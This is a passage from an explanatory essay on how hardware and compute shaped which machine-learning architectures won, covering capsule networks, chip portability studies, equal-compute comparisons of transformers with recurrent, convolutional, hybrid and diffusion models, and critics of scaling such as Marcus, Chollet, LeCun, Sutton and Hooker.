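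Some of this gap was due to software that nobody had written yet. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), a student project at Princeton by Nair and Jiang, used automatically generated kernels to speed up the training of a capsule network 2.2 times. On the hardware side, *CapsAcc* (2018) found that the layer that does the routing was about ten times slower on a GPU than the layers before it, and proposed a special chip for capsule networks.

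This shows that an unusual idea can be hard to test, but not that a better idea lost. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, re-examined a result that had made capsule networks look promising. In that test, networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify digits that had been rotated, stretched or shifted. The original capsule network scored 79 per cent, and the convolutional network it was compared with scored 66. Gu and colleagues found that the convolutional network was a weak comparison because it lacked a standard component that averages each feature over the whole image, which makes the feature's exact location matter less. A simple convolutional network with this component scored 94 per cent with 5.3 million parameters, compared with the capsule network's 13.5 million.

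Removing the routing from the capsule network raised its score from 79 to 82 per cent, so one of the operations that ran so badly on GPUs was also lowering the network's accuracy on this test. Researchers who gave up on capsules because they were slow may have been right to do so, although slowness was the wrong reason.

Results on small pictures of digits can't settle the question for large models, and a simplified capsule network reached 93 per cent on the same test, nearly matching the convolutional one. *Learning with Capsules* also lists several tasks with little training data on which capsules did better. In one study of brain tumours, a capsule network classified 90.9 per cent of scans correctly, compared with 88.3 per cent for the best convolutional networks. The survey concludes that nobody can properly test capsules at scale until hardware and software improve. It also notes that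 attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the parts of a text, resembles routing, because both measure how well lists of numbers agree. If so, a version of the idea did succeed, in a form that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications.

### What it costs to change chips

One unlucky architecture is weak evidence about the whole field. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured more broadly how much standard software still works when a researcher moves from one type of chip to another. They took 63 to 65 ready-made functions, some very common and some rarely used, from each of three software libraries (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX) and ran them on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU.

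| Library | Failed partly or fully on GPU | Failed partly or fully on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Common functions did no better than rare ones. Of PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46 per cent failed at least partly on the TPU. Among the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 81.4 per cent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. The slowdown was largest for a sorting function, which went from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second.

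The results for JAX suggest that the software caused more of the problems than the chip did. Google developed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 91.8 per cent of its functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU. PyTorch gained TPU support later, through a separate add-on. A researcher willing to rewrite everything in JAX could therefore have avoided most of these problems, but few people want to rewrite years of work to try one idea.

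The figures probably overstate how much slower a real project would have been. Each test was a short run of a single function, so the time includes fixed overhead, such as preparing the code for the chip and moving data to it, that would add little to a training run of several weeks. The standard convolution function, which accounts for most of the computation in many vision models, was only about 1.5 times slower on the TPU. A partial failure could also be as minor as one unsupported number format.

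In another respect, the study may understate how much hardware holds back unusual ideas. Mince and colleagues measured what is lost when software moves between GPUs and TPUs, which are both very good at multiplying large tables of numbers. An idea that doesn't rely on such multiplication would run into difficulties on either chip.

Mince and colleagues ran their tests on software from 2022 and 2023, and much has changed since. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which replaces the add-on that did so badly in the study. Simpson (2026) describes it in *Introducing TorchTPU* as a native way to run PyTorch on TPUs. In the Chinese news report *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家*, 智东西 (2026) says Google has tested it on up to 8,000 chips and reached up to 52 per cent of peak speed while training Qwen3-8B. Amazon released similar software for its own AI chips the same week, according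 to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位*.

This should make it much easier to move a standard model away from Nvidia's chips, but it may help less with unusual models. Qwen3-8B is a transformer, and so are most of the models that LMSYS (2026) lists as already running on TPUs through SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that kernels remain specific to the TPU even with TorchTPU. Someone who invents a new operation may still have to write a fast kernel for every type of chip. Mince and colleagues tested single functions instead of popular models for this reason, and repeating their test on the new software would help show how much of the 44 per cent remains.

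AI-written code could lower this barrier. According to 杨, Google has released tools that AI agents use to move programs to TPUs and fix the errors that come up. Agents should be well suited to writing fast kernels, because a program can check whether the output is correct and measure how long it took. If they become good at it, a researcher with an odd idea will no longer need a specialist to find out how well the idea can run. Agents can't help where the chip itself is the obstacle, as with 4,096 steps that have to happen in order.

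Newer chips make that obstacle relatively larger. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, Google's sixth-generation TPU has 4.7 times the peak speed of one of its predecessors. In the 4,096-token example, doubling the peak speed would nearly halve the transformer layer's time but not change the recurrent layer's, which is nearly all spent waiting.

New companies don't necessarily bring new kinds of chip, either. The start-ups Hooker described in 2020 mostly wanted to run deep networks faster. More unusual designs exist. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind mention Stella Nera, a chip design that replaces multiplication with looking up stored values and adding them. They also mention fast feedforward networks, which send each input down one branch of a tree so that most of the network does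 no work. But they consider such alternatives far from mainstream. Nobody uses them because they lack software support, which nobody provides because there are no users.

### Would the losers have won on other chips?

Showing that an idea won because of the hardware requires knowing how its rivals would have done on hardware that suited them. The historical record doesn't include that comparison, and Hooker admits that it is hard to model. Researchers can partly make this comparison by counting operations instead of hours, as Barham and Isard did, or by giving rival designs the same compute. Neither method shows how well a neglected idea would work after ten years of improvement on a chip built for it.

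Another objection is that running well on real machines is part of what makes an idea good. A hospital that needs its scans classified this week can't use a method that would be faster on a chip that doesn't exist. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg set out this view before arguing against it. On this view, deep learning won fairly because it delivered better results with more hardware, and a field that shares one type of chip can put all its effort into making that type cheaper. They reply that the fit is partly the product of earlier choices. Chips that multiply matrices quickly attract researchers to methods that rely on matrix multiplication, and the success of those methods persuades companies to specialise the chips further. This is another case of the increasing returns that keep a leading technology ahead.

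Whether efficiency on existing chips counts as merit depends on who is paying and over what period. Suppose that method B needs a quarter of the operations of method A for the same accuracy, but runs at only 5 per cent of the chip's peak speed, compared with 50 per cent for A. B then takes 2.5 times as long as A, though it would be four times as fast on a chip that suited both equally well. For a graduate student choosing a thesis topic, A is the better method. Hooker cites a cost of $30 million to $80 million for a new generation of chip, and a development time of two to three years. A company that spends $1 billion on running A could save up to $750 million by switching to B on a chip that suited it, enough to pay for the chip several times over.

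So the main barrier for the largest companies may now be a lack of evidence rather than the price of a chip. Nobody knows in advance that B needs a quarter of the operations at full size, and the cheapest way to find out is to run a large experiment on existing chips, where B does badly. Hooker adds that a new chip pays off only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers concentrate on methods that already have customers.

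Designers adapt chips to ideas that have succeeded. Google built the TPU for neural networks after they had succeeded on GPUs, and the hardware support for zero weights followed years of research on pruning. The word "lottery" therefore describes the arrival of the GPU better than what came later. Deep learning benefited by luck from a chip whose development gamers had paid for. It has depended less on luck since, because companies now design chips around it. This doesn't help ideas that have yet to succeed on existing chips.

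Researchers also adapt their ideas to the chips. Some newer recurrent networks use updates simple enough for a chip to combine in parallel, which removes most of the 4,096-step wait during training. An idea that can be adapted this way has a chance of succeeding on the available chips. Ideas that stop working when rearranged into large multiplications are most at risk, and there is no good estimate of how many exist.

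Dotan and Milli argue that "better" has no meaning until someone decides on the conditions of the test. Some methods do best with little data and compute, but others, including deep learning, overtake them when both are plentiful. They also argue that the field adopted deep learning at the same time as it adopted the habit of testing with plenty of data and compute, so each made the other look reasonable. A Swiss team had won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the 16 months before AlexNet's ImageNet victory, with far less effect. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet made the difference partly because its size convinced people that larger datasets were the way forward.

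They also argue that this choice of conditions carries social values. A method that needs many GPUs favors rich companies and makes everyone else depend on those companies. It also uses more energy, and its demand for data can conflict with privacy. They point out that the existence of GPUs doesn't by itself mean researchers should judge methods by how well they perform on large numbers of GPUs.

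A network that misreads fewer scans is more accurate, no matter who owns the chips. But accuracy with unlimited resources is only one reasonable basis for comparing methods. A clinic with 300 scans and an ordinary computer could rank the same methods in the opposite order, and it would be right to use its own ranking.

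## Do rival designs catch up when given the same compute?

Some rival designs do catch up. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced still need many times more compute to reach the same loss. But redesigned recurrent networks match or beat an ordinary transformer in tests of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and convolutional networks match transformers on images. Several leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, now combine recurrent layers with a transformer's attention layers. All of these rivals are neural networks, so we can learn little from these results about approaches outside deep learning.

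### What a fair test holds equal

Comparing models with the same number of parameters is easiest, but it can mislead because some designs use each parameter more often than others. Kaplan and colleagues tried a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. It did slightly better than a standard transformer of equal size, but only by doing more calculation per parameter. Most later studies therefore compare models at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

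Two designs that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time to run, because some designs suit GPUs better than others. Speed also depends on the length of the text. Linear attention replaces the comparison of every token with every other by a running summary, which saves a lot of work on long texts but little on short ones. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention becomes faster than standard attention at about 8,000 tokens. Two laboratories with the same budget could therefore rank the designs differently if one trained on longer documents.

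The models should also train on the same data and get the same amount of tuning, the search for good settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. Tuning is hardest to equalise because transformers have had years of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how poor tuning can mislead. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training method, was inherently worse for transformers than a newer method called Adam, until a 2025 study almost closed the gap by choosing better settings.

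Finally, a fair test needs several sizes. Suppose that two designs follow these invented scaling laws, where C is compute in multiples of a small test run:

transformer: loss = 4.0 × C^(−0.06)

rival: loss = 3.9 × C^(−0.05)

In the small test run, the rival has the lower loss, at 3.9 against the transformer's 4.0. The curves cross at about 13 times that compute, and at a million times, the transformer's loss is 1.75 and the rival's is 1.95. The gap looks larger when measured in compute. To match a transformer trained with 1,000 times the test run's compute, the rival needs 2.4 times as much compute as the transformer. At a million times, it needs nearly ten times as much. Most of the studies below report this ratio, called the compute multiple.

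### The rivals of 2020

One likely reason for such a crossing is that small models mostly learn local patterns, such as common phrases, which many designs learn equally well, while further progress depends on using text from further back. Kaplan and colleagues found signs of this when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the 2010s, on the same data and with 1,024 tokens at a time. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The comparison was at equal numbers of parameters, so it doesn't show how many times more compute LSTMs would need to match transformers.

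In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models of ten architectures, the smallest with about 15 million parameters. Several designs matched the transformer at small sizes but fell behind as they grew. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, for the standard transformer and two of its rivals. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, mixes attention with convolutions, while the lightweight convolutional network combines only nearby words.

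| Parameters | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 51.3 |
| 60–79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 59.9 |
| 210–223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| 0.7–1 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 |
| 2.2–2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 |

The convolutional network was behind on these tests from the start, but at the smallest size it predicted text almost as well as the transformer, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47. At the largest size, its loss was 1.75 and the transformer's was 1.49. The Performer, an early form of linear attention, did even worse. Its loss fell by only about 3 per cent between the third size and the fourth, while the transformer's fell by about 8 per cent.

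Tay and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer scaled best of the ten designs, though it was not the best at every size. But they enlarged most of the rivals using the transformer's recipe, which may not have suited those designs. Poor scaling can distort the results, as it did for the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, which is a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its 30-billion-parameter version did worse than its 4-billion-parameter version, and Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that the larger result is unreliable because the model was badly scaled. Without the footnote, a reader might have concluded that mixtures of experts stop improving as they grow. They are now common in the largest models, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate their benefit at about a factor of two in compute.

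Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for both. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. If the trend continued, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute at 2017 training budgets and about 350 times as much at 2023 budgets.

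The last figure is a long extrapolation. If the largest transformer in the experiment trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10^17 operations, and the budget for 2023 is 130,000 times that. A small error in either slope would change the answer greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published research on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. The measured multiples of 7.9 and 29 are much more reliable. They are based on operations rather than hours, so the LSTM's poor fit with GPUs can't explain them. Chips may have helped the transformer win sooner, but it also used each operation more efficiently.

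Because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a university group with a small budget would have seen only a fraction of it. Anyone looking for the next good idea faces the same problem. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale and about 3,360 times at large scale, with most of the large-scale gain coming from the switch to transformers.

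### Convolutional networks on images

In vision, the transformer's lead mostly disappeared once researchers gave convolutional networks a comparable amount of compute. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that the new design needed between a quarter and half as much compute as a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, to reach the same accuracy. By 2023 most researchers believed that convolutional networks couldn't compete when trained on billions of images.

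Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many of the comparisons used the original ResNet, which was years out of date. They trained the NFNet, a newer convolutional network, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its design. After further training on ImageNet, their best model classified 90.4 per cent of images correctly. It used about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chip. By their estimate, a vision transformer with 90.2 per cent accuracy would need 120,000 core-hours on the same chip, and one with 90.45 per cent would need 280,000.

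Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracy figures from earlier publications, whose models had trained on a slightly different set of images. They also estimated their own compute by eye from typical training speeds. Any resulting errors could easily reverse a lead of 10,000 core-hours, but they could hardly hide a fourfold disadvantage.

The comparison also depended on the chip. The NFNet code suited Google's TPU-v4, on which the convolutional network needed slightly fewer core-hours than the transformer with 90.2 per cent accuracy. On the older TPU-v3, the same network would have needed about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently in thousands), slightly more than the transformer's 210,000.

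Transformers replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision anyway. One practical reason, which Smith and colleagues mention, is that a model that handles both text and images can use similar components for both. This is a real advantage, but it depends on transformers already being the standard for text. If language researchers had settled on another design, vision researchers would have had the same reason to adopt that one.

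### Recurrent networks after a redesign

A classic LSTM forces a chip to work step by step because it passes its summary through a curved function at every token. Newer recurrent networks keep the update linear. If S is the summary, and A and B are quantities computed from each token, then:

after token 1: S₁ = A₁S₀ + B₁

after token 2: S₂ = A₂S₁ + B₂ = (A₂A₁)S₀ + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

The second line has the same form as the first, so two steps have become one. The terms in brackets don't depend on the summary, so a chip can merge all the pairs of neighbouring tokens at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 4,096 tokens this takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. Mamba and other state space models, Gated DeltaNet, and xLSTM (a successor to the LSTM) all use some version of this idea.

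The largest test of the xLSTM comes from its own developers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The biggest run used 8.5 × 10^22 operations, far more than Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 budget. At every level of compute, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Llama 2-style transformer. When each model was the best size for its budget, xLSTMs and transformers of equal size had about the same loss. The xLSTM did better at a given budget because it uses less compute to relate tokens, which left more for extra parameters.

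Beck and colleagues trained both designs with settings derived from an earlier xLSTM, so this time the tuning may have favoured the recurrent network. Most of their runs also used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which full attention already takes a lot of compute. Their transformer, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Developers have since reduced the compute that attention needs, for instance by limiting most layers to the previous few thousand tokens, so a newer transformer would probably have been harder to beat.

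The Allen Institute for AI compared a hybrid with such a transformer, its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which uses the limited form of attention in three quarters of its layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept full attention in the rest, and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after 49 per cent fewer tokens, and matched its loss on ordinary web text after 35 per cent fewer.

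Merrill and colleagues think the combination works because the two kinds of layer have opposite weaknesses. Attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so it can look up an exact detail, but it has trouble following a long chain of changes. A recurrent layer follows the changes well but must compress everything into a fixed-size summary. They tested this by training small models on short computer programs. The transformer retrieved one entry from a long list nearly perfectly but was poor at tracking a variable through many updates. The recurrent network showed the opposite pattern, and the hybrid did well at both tasks. The hybrid also needs less memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one of its recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte, compared with 128 megabytes for a common form of full attention.

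The headline figure makes the advantage look more certain than it is. The hybrid was slightly larger, and a few of its training settings differed from Olmo 3's. Before the final stages of training, it was worse at writing code. Its largest gain was on long documents, where it scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens, but its score was only 76.9 when both models used the same method of adapting to long texts. Merrill and colleagues also ran a more closely matched study with models of up to about a billion parameters. It projects a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer at 10^22 operations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Still, both the large run and the small ones favour the hybrid, and neither shows any sign that it falls behind as it grows.

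Developers have found hybrids convincing enough to use in some of their biggest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to Kimi's announcement, is built on Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer related to Gated DeltaNet. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of the much smaller Kimi Linear. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the strongest open-weight model in late 2026. It has 69 of these recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026), and Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines attention with Mamba layers. IBM's Granite 4 is also a hybrid, according to Interconnects'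 *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*.

In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka describes a team that tried linear attention but returned to regular attention because the linear kind, which had seemed fine on ordinary prompts, was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. A lower loss doesn't guarantee good results on the tasks people care about. It is also unclear how far the trend extends, since the companies with the strongest closed models disclose little about their designs.

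Hybrids also differ only modestly from the transformer. A Gated DeltaNet layer takes the same inputs as an attention layer and can directly replace one, so Merrill and colleagues could keep nearly everything else about Olmo 3, including its data and most of its training code. A rival that needed its own data, code and training method would have taken far more work to try.

### Language models that don't write from left to right

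Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time and never go back. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, in whatever order is easiest. This can make it generate text much faster. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites open-weight diffusion models that produce text about 2.5 times as fast as comparable autoregressive ones, and commercial systems whose makers report speedups of up to ten times.

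The drawback is the cost of training. A 2025 study by Nie and colleagues put the compute multiple at 16, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduced the figure, then lowered it to 14 with a less noisy training objective. Wang and colleagues suspected that much of the gap came from outdated methods. They trained about 1,700 models with budgets of up to 10^20 operations and brought in newer methods one at a time:

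| Diffusion model | Compute multiple |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored the old way | 17.8 |
| Same models, scored in the order they fill in blanks | 12.8 |
| Text written in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Separate parts of the network for finished and unfinished text | 7.8 |
| Same, with blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| Same, with blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

More than a quarter of the original gap came from a measurement error. The old score averaged over random orders of filling in the blanks, but the models never use random orders in practice. Changing the score only required re-evaluating existing models.

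Smaller blocks narrow the gap partly by making diffusion more like the standard method, since a model that wrote in blocks of one token would be autoregressive. They also give up some of diffusion's speed, because the model can fill in at most one block at a time. Even at three times the training compute, diffusion may be worthwhile for a company that spends much more on running a model than on training it.

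A compute multiple can also make a gap sound larger than it is. In Wang and colleagues' fitted curves, a multiple of 3.0 means a loss about 7 per cent higher at the same budget, and a multiple of 12.8 means a loss about 17 per cent higher. The diffusion curves fall slightly faster than the autoregressive one, but at that rate the model that handles the whole text at once would match the autoregressive model only at around 10^37 operations, which is more than anyone will ever be able to run.

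The ranking changes when text is the scarce resource. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models do better than autoregressive models when trained many times on the same limited data, because they keep learning from repetition for longer. Wang and colleagues built all their diffusion models out of transformer layers, so diffusion is not a rival to the transformer.

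### Rivals outside deep learning

Every design discussed so far belongs to deep learning. Other approaches include symbolic reasoning, program synthesis and probabilistic programming. Program synthesis searches for a short program that fits a set of examples. In probabilistic programming, a person describes how the data might have come about, and the computer infers the likely causes from the data.

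It is much harder to design an equal-compute test for systems built from logical rules. A set of logical rules assigns no probability to the next word, so it has no loss to plot against compute. One could compare success on a task instead, but the choice of task may decide which system wins. A test that counts only operations also leaves out human labour, both the two years that experts might spend writing rules and the work of the millions of people who wrote the text that language models learn from.

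Extra compute may help a symbolic method very little unless something guides its search. Suppose a synthesiser builds programs from 20 possible instructions. It can build 3.2 million programs of five instructions and about 10 trillion of ten. If it tries them all, 10,000 times more compute lets it search programs only three instructions longer. Practical synthesisers rule out many candidates early, but for large problems they still need a way to guess which programs are promising. A neural network can supply the guesses, but the method is then no longer purely symbolic.

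A language model paired with a proof checker raises the same difficulty. The model proposes steps in a mathematical proof, and the checker, a conventional program, accepts only those that follow from fixed logical rules. Nearly all the compute goes into the network, so by that measure the system is deep learning, but the guarantee that the proof is correct comes entirely from the checker. When the checker's verdicts also serve as the training reward, symbolic logic shapes the network's weights too. One could reasonably count the system as deep learning, symbolic AI or both, and its success doesn't show how either part would have done alone. Removing the checker and measuring the drop in performance would show what it contributes to that system, but not what symbolic methods could achieve with a comparable investment of their own.

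### Luck and merit

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that people overstate the role of architecture, and that a similarly massive push behind something like a traditional recurrent network might have achieved similar results. Later experiments partly support this. Recurrent networks with a linear update keep up with transformers at equal compute, but an old LSTM does not, so money and data alone would probably not have been enough. The linear-update design did not depend on the transformer, and if researchers had worked it out a few years earlier, today's standard model might well have been mostly recurrent.

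In the same collection, Alex Smola argued that chips now suit transformers so well that a new design must either beat transformers by a wide margin or use the same hardware acceleration. The successful recurrent networks use the same acceleration. The rivals in these tests are therefore an unusual sample. They were tested because they already ran well on existing chips and fitted into existing software, and because somebody was willing to pay. Wang and colleagues' study alone took about 136,000 GPU-hours on one of Nvidia's most powerful types of chip.

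An equal-compute test also judges a design only in its current form. If Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs had been the last recurrent networks anyone built, their results would have looked like strong evidence that recurrence was a dead end. Further years of work on the update rule showed otherwise. An idea that hasn't had that kind of work may be as poor as it looks, or it may need a redesign like the one recurrent networks got, and giving it more compute today would not show which.

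## Has scaling crowded out better approaches?

Scaling has drawn some people and attention away from other approaches, but nobody has shown that any of those approaches would have done better with more. Most forecasts that scaling would soon stop working have been wrong. Critics of scaling have a stronger case on tasks whose results no program can check. Current models are still weak at those tasks, but the critics' own proposals are unproven on them too.

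### Two complaints about scaling

Some critics forecast that bigger models, more data and more compute will soon stop bringing much improvement. Others object to the opportunity cost of scaling, arguing that the same money and people would achieve more elsewhere. Either criticism could be right while the other is wrong, since scaling could keep working for decades and still be a poor use of money, or stop working tomorrow with nothing better available. A new benchmark record is therefore evidence against the forecast but hardly affects the argument about opportunity cost.

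Even the forecast can be hard to test. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that a model's error falls with compute along a regular curve, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. Measurements could refute the weak hypothesis, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute the strong one, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. A forecast that scaling will stop producing progress can't be refuted either, unless it specifies something that larger models will be unable to do.

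### What the critics want instead

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known forecast in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His main evidence was that language models kept inventing facts and failing at simple reasoning even as they grew. In another early post, he added that the world might run short of text and computing power. The post cites an estimate that scaling models up to master BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. Marcus wants hybrids, in which neural networks recognise patterns and symbolic programs handle facts, rules and logic.

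François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so a high score after a huge amount of practice is poor evidence of it. He designed the ARC puzzles to test this efficiency. Each has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. Chollet favours program synthesis, with a neural network to guide the search, and co-founded the company Ndea to pursue it. In a 2024 interview he estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, because it had led the top laboratories to stop publishing and drawn nearly everyone into language models. He explained why he thought there had been a delay but gave no calculation of its length.

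Yann LeCun has called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, and in 2024 advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on them. LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that learns from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will change. It predicts an abstract summary of the future, so it doesn't waste effort on unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. One of LeCun's arguments against language models is arithmetical. If each token has an independent chance e of putting an answer on the wrong track, and the model can't recover, then:

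chance that n tokens are all right = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error, the chance of an error-free answer is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000. This calculation does not hold if the model can detect a mistake and go back to correct it.

World models have had some success in robotics. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could plan how an arm in an unfamiliar laboratory should pick up and put down objects. It succeeded in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object. This is good evidence that a robot can learn from video with little practice of its own, but it is a long way from human-level AI. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformer layers, so LeCun's disagreement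 with the language-model companies is more about what to predict and from which data than about architecture.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions. He wants agents that pursue goals and keep learning for as long as they run. Standard deep learning is bad at continual learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent early in the series to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline, so the problem may be solvable within deep learning.

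One critic of scaling is Ilya Sutskever, who helped create both AlexNet and the GPT models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew more data and compute would improve the model, whereas researchers told to come up with something new might find nothing. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, because they generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours.

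Sutskever told Patel that better value functions would help. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well it is going, so a model can learn from a bad decision without waiting thousands of steps for the result. But he added that a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. So value functions would save compute but not solve the problem of generalisation, and Sutskever offered no specific remedy for that problem in that part of the interview. A clip in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) contains the complaint about opportunity cost, that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone started doing the same thing. When Sutskever made similar remarks in 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less money than its rivals and so benefits if people believe that scale matters less.

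Sara Hooker combines both complaints in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Hooker argues that training compute has become an unreliable predictor of performance, and that much recent progress has come from techniques that add little of it, such as better instructions and examples after the initial training. Hooker also blames the belief in scaling for marginalising universities and prompting companies to stop publishing, and expects future gains from synthetic data, more computation when models answer, and better interfaces between people and AI. The main evidence is that small new models beat large old ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

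Counting parameters makes this trend look more dramatic than it is, because developers have also trained small models for longer. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 38 × 10^23 operations

Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as the smaller model but used only about five times as much compute. The smaller model still did better with about a fifth of the compute, which is strong evidence that methods and data matter. It doesn't show that more compute has stopped helping, because a larger model trained with the same newer methods could do better still. Some small models are also trained on the outputs of large ones, so the large ones have to be trained first.

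The oldest of these complaints that scaling diverts effort from other approaches is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that language models learn patterns in text without learning what the text means, so researchers who chase high scores with ever-larger models may be making less progress towards understanding than they think. They asked researchers to consider financial cost and environmental impact before building a model, and to choose and document training data more carefully. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, went further and rejected the goal of machines that outperform people, preferring tools that help people think and cooperate. No benchmark result could refute their objection, because they would consider scaling a mistake even if it were the fastest way to human-level AI.

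### How many researchers share these doubts?

The most-quoted survey comes from a panel that Francesca Rossi chaired for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which published the panel's report in March 2025. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics and a fifth were from companies. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

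A respondent who expects scaling to improve models for another ten years could still have answered "unlikely" if their idea of AGI was demanding enough. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which had just appeared. They were volunteers, not a random sample of researchers. Academics have less to gain from scaling than company researchers do, which could make them more objective or more resentful. The survey is good evidence that doubts were common among researchers in early 2025, but it measured their forecasts, not their views on whether another approach would have made better use of the money.

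### The case for scaling

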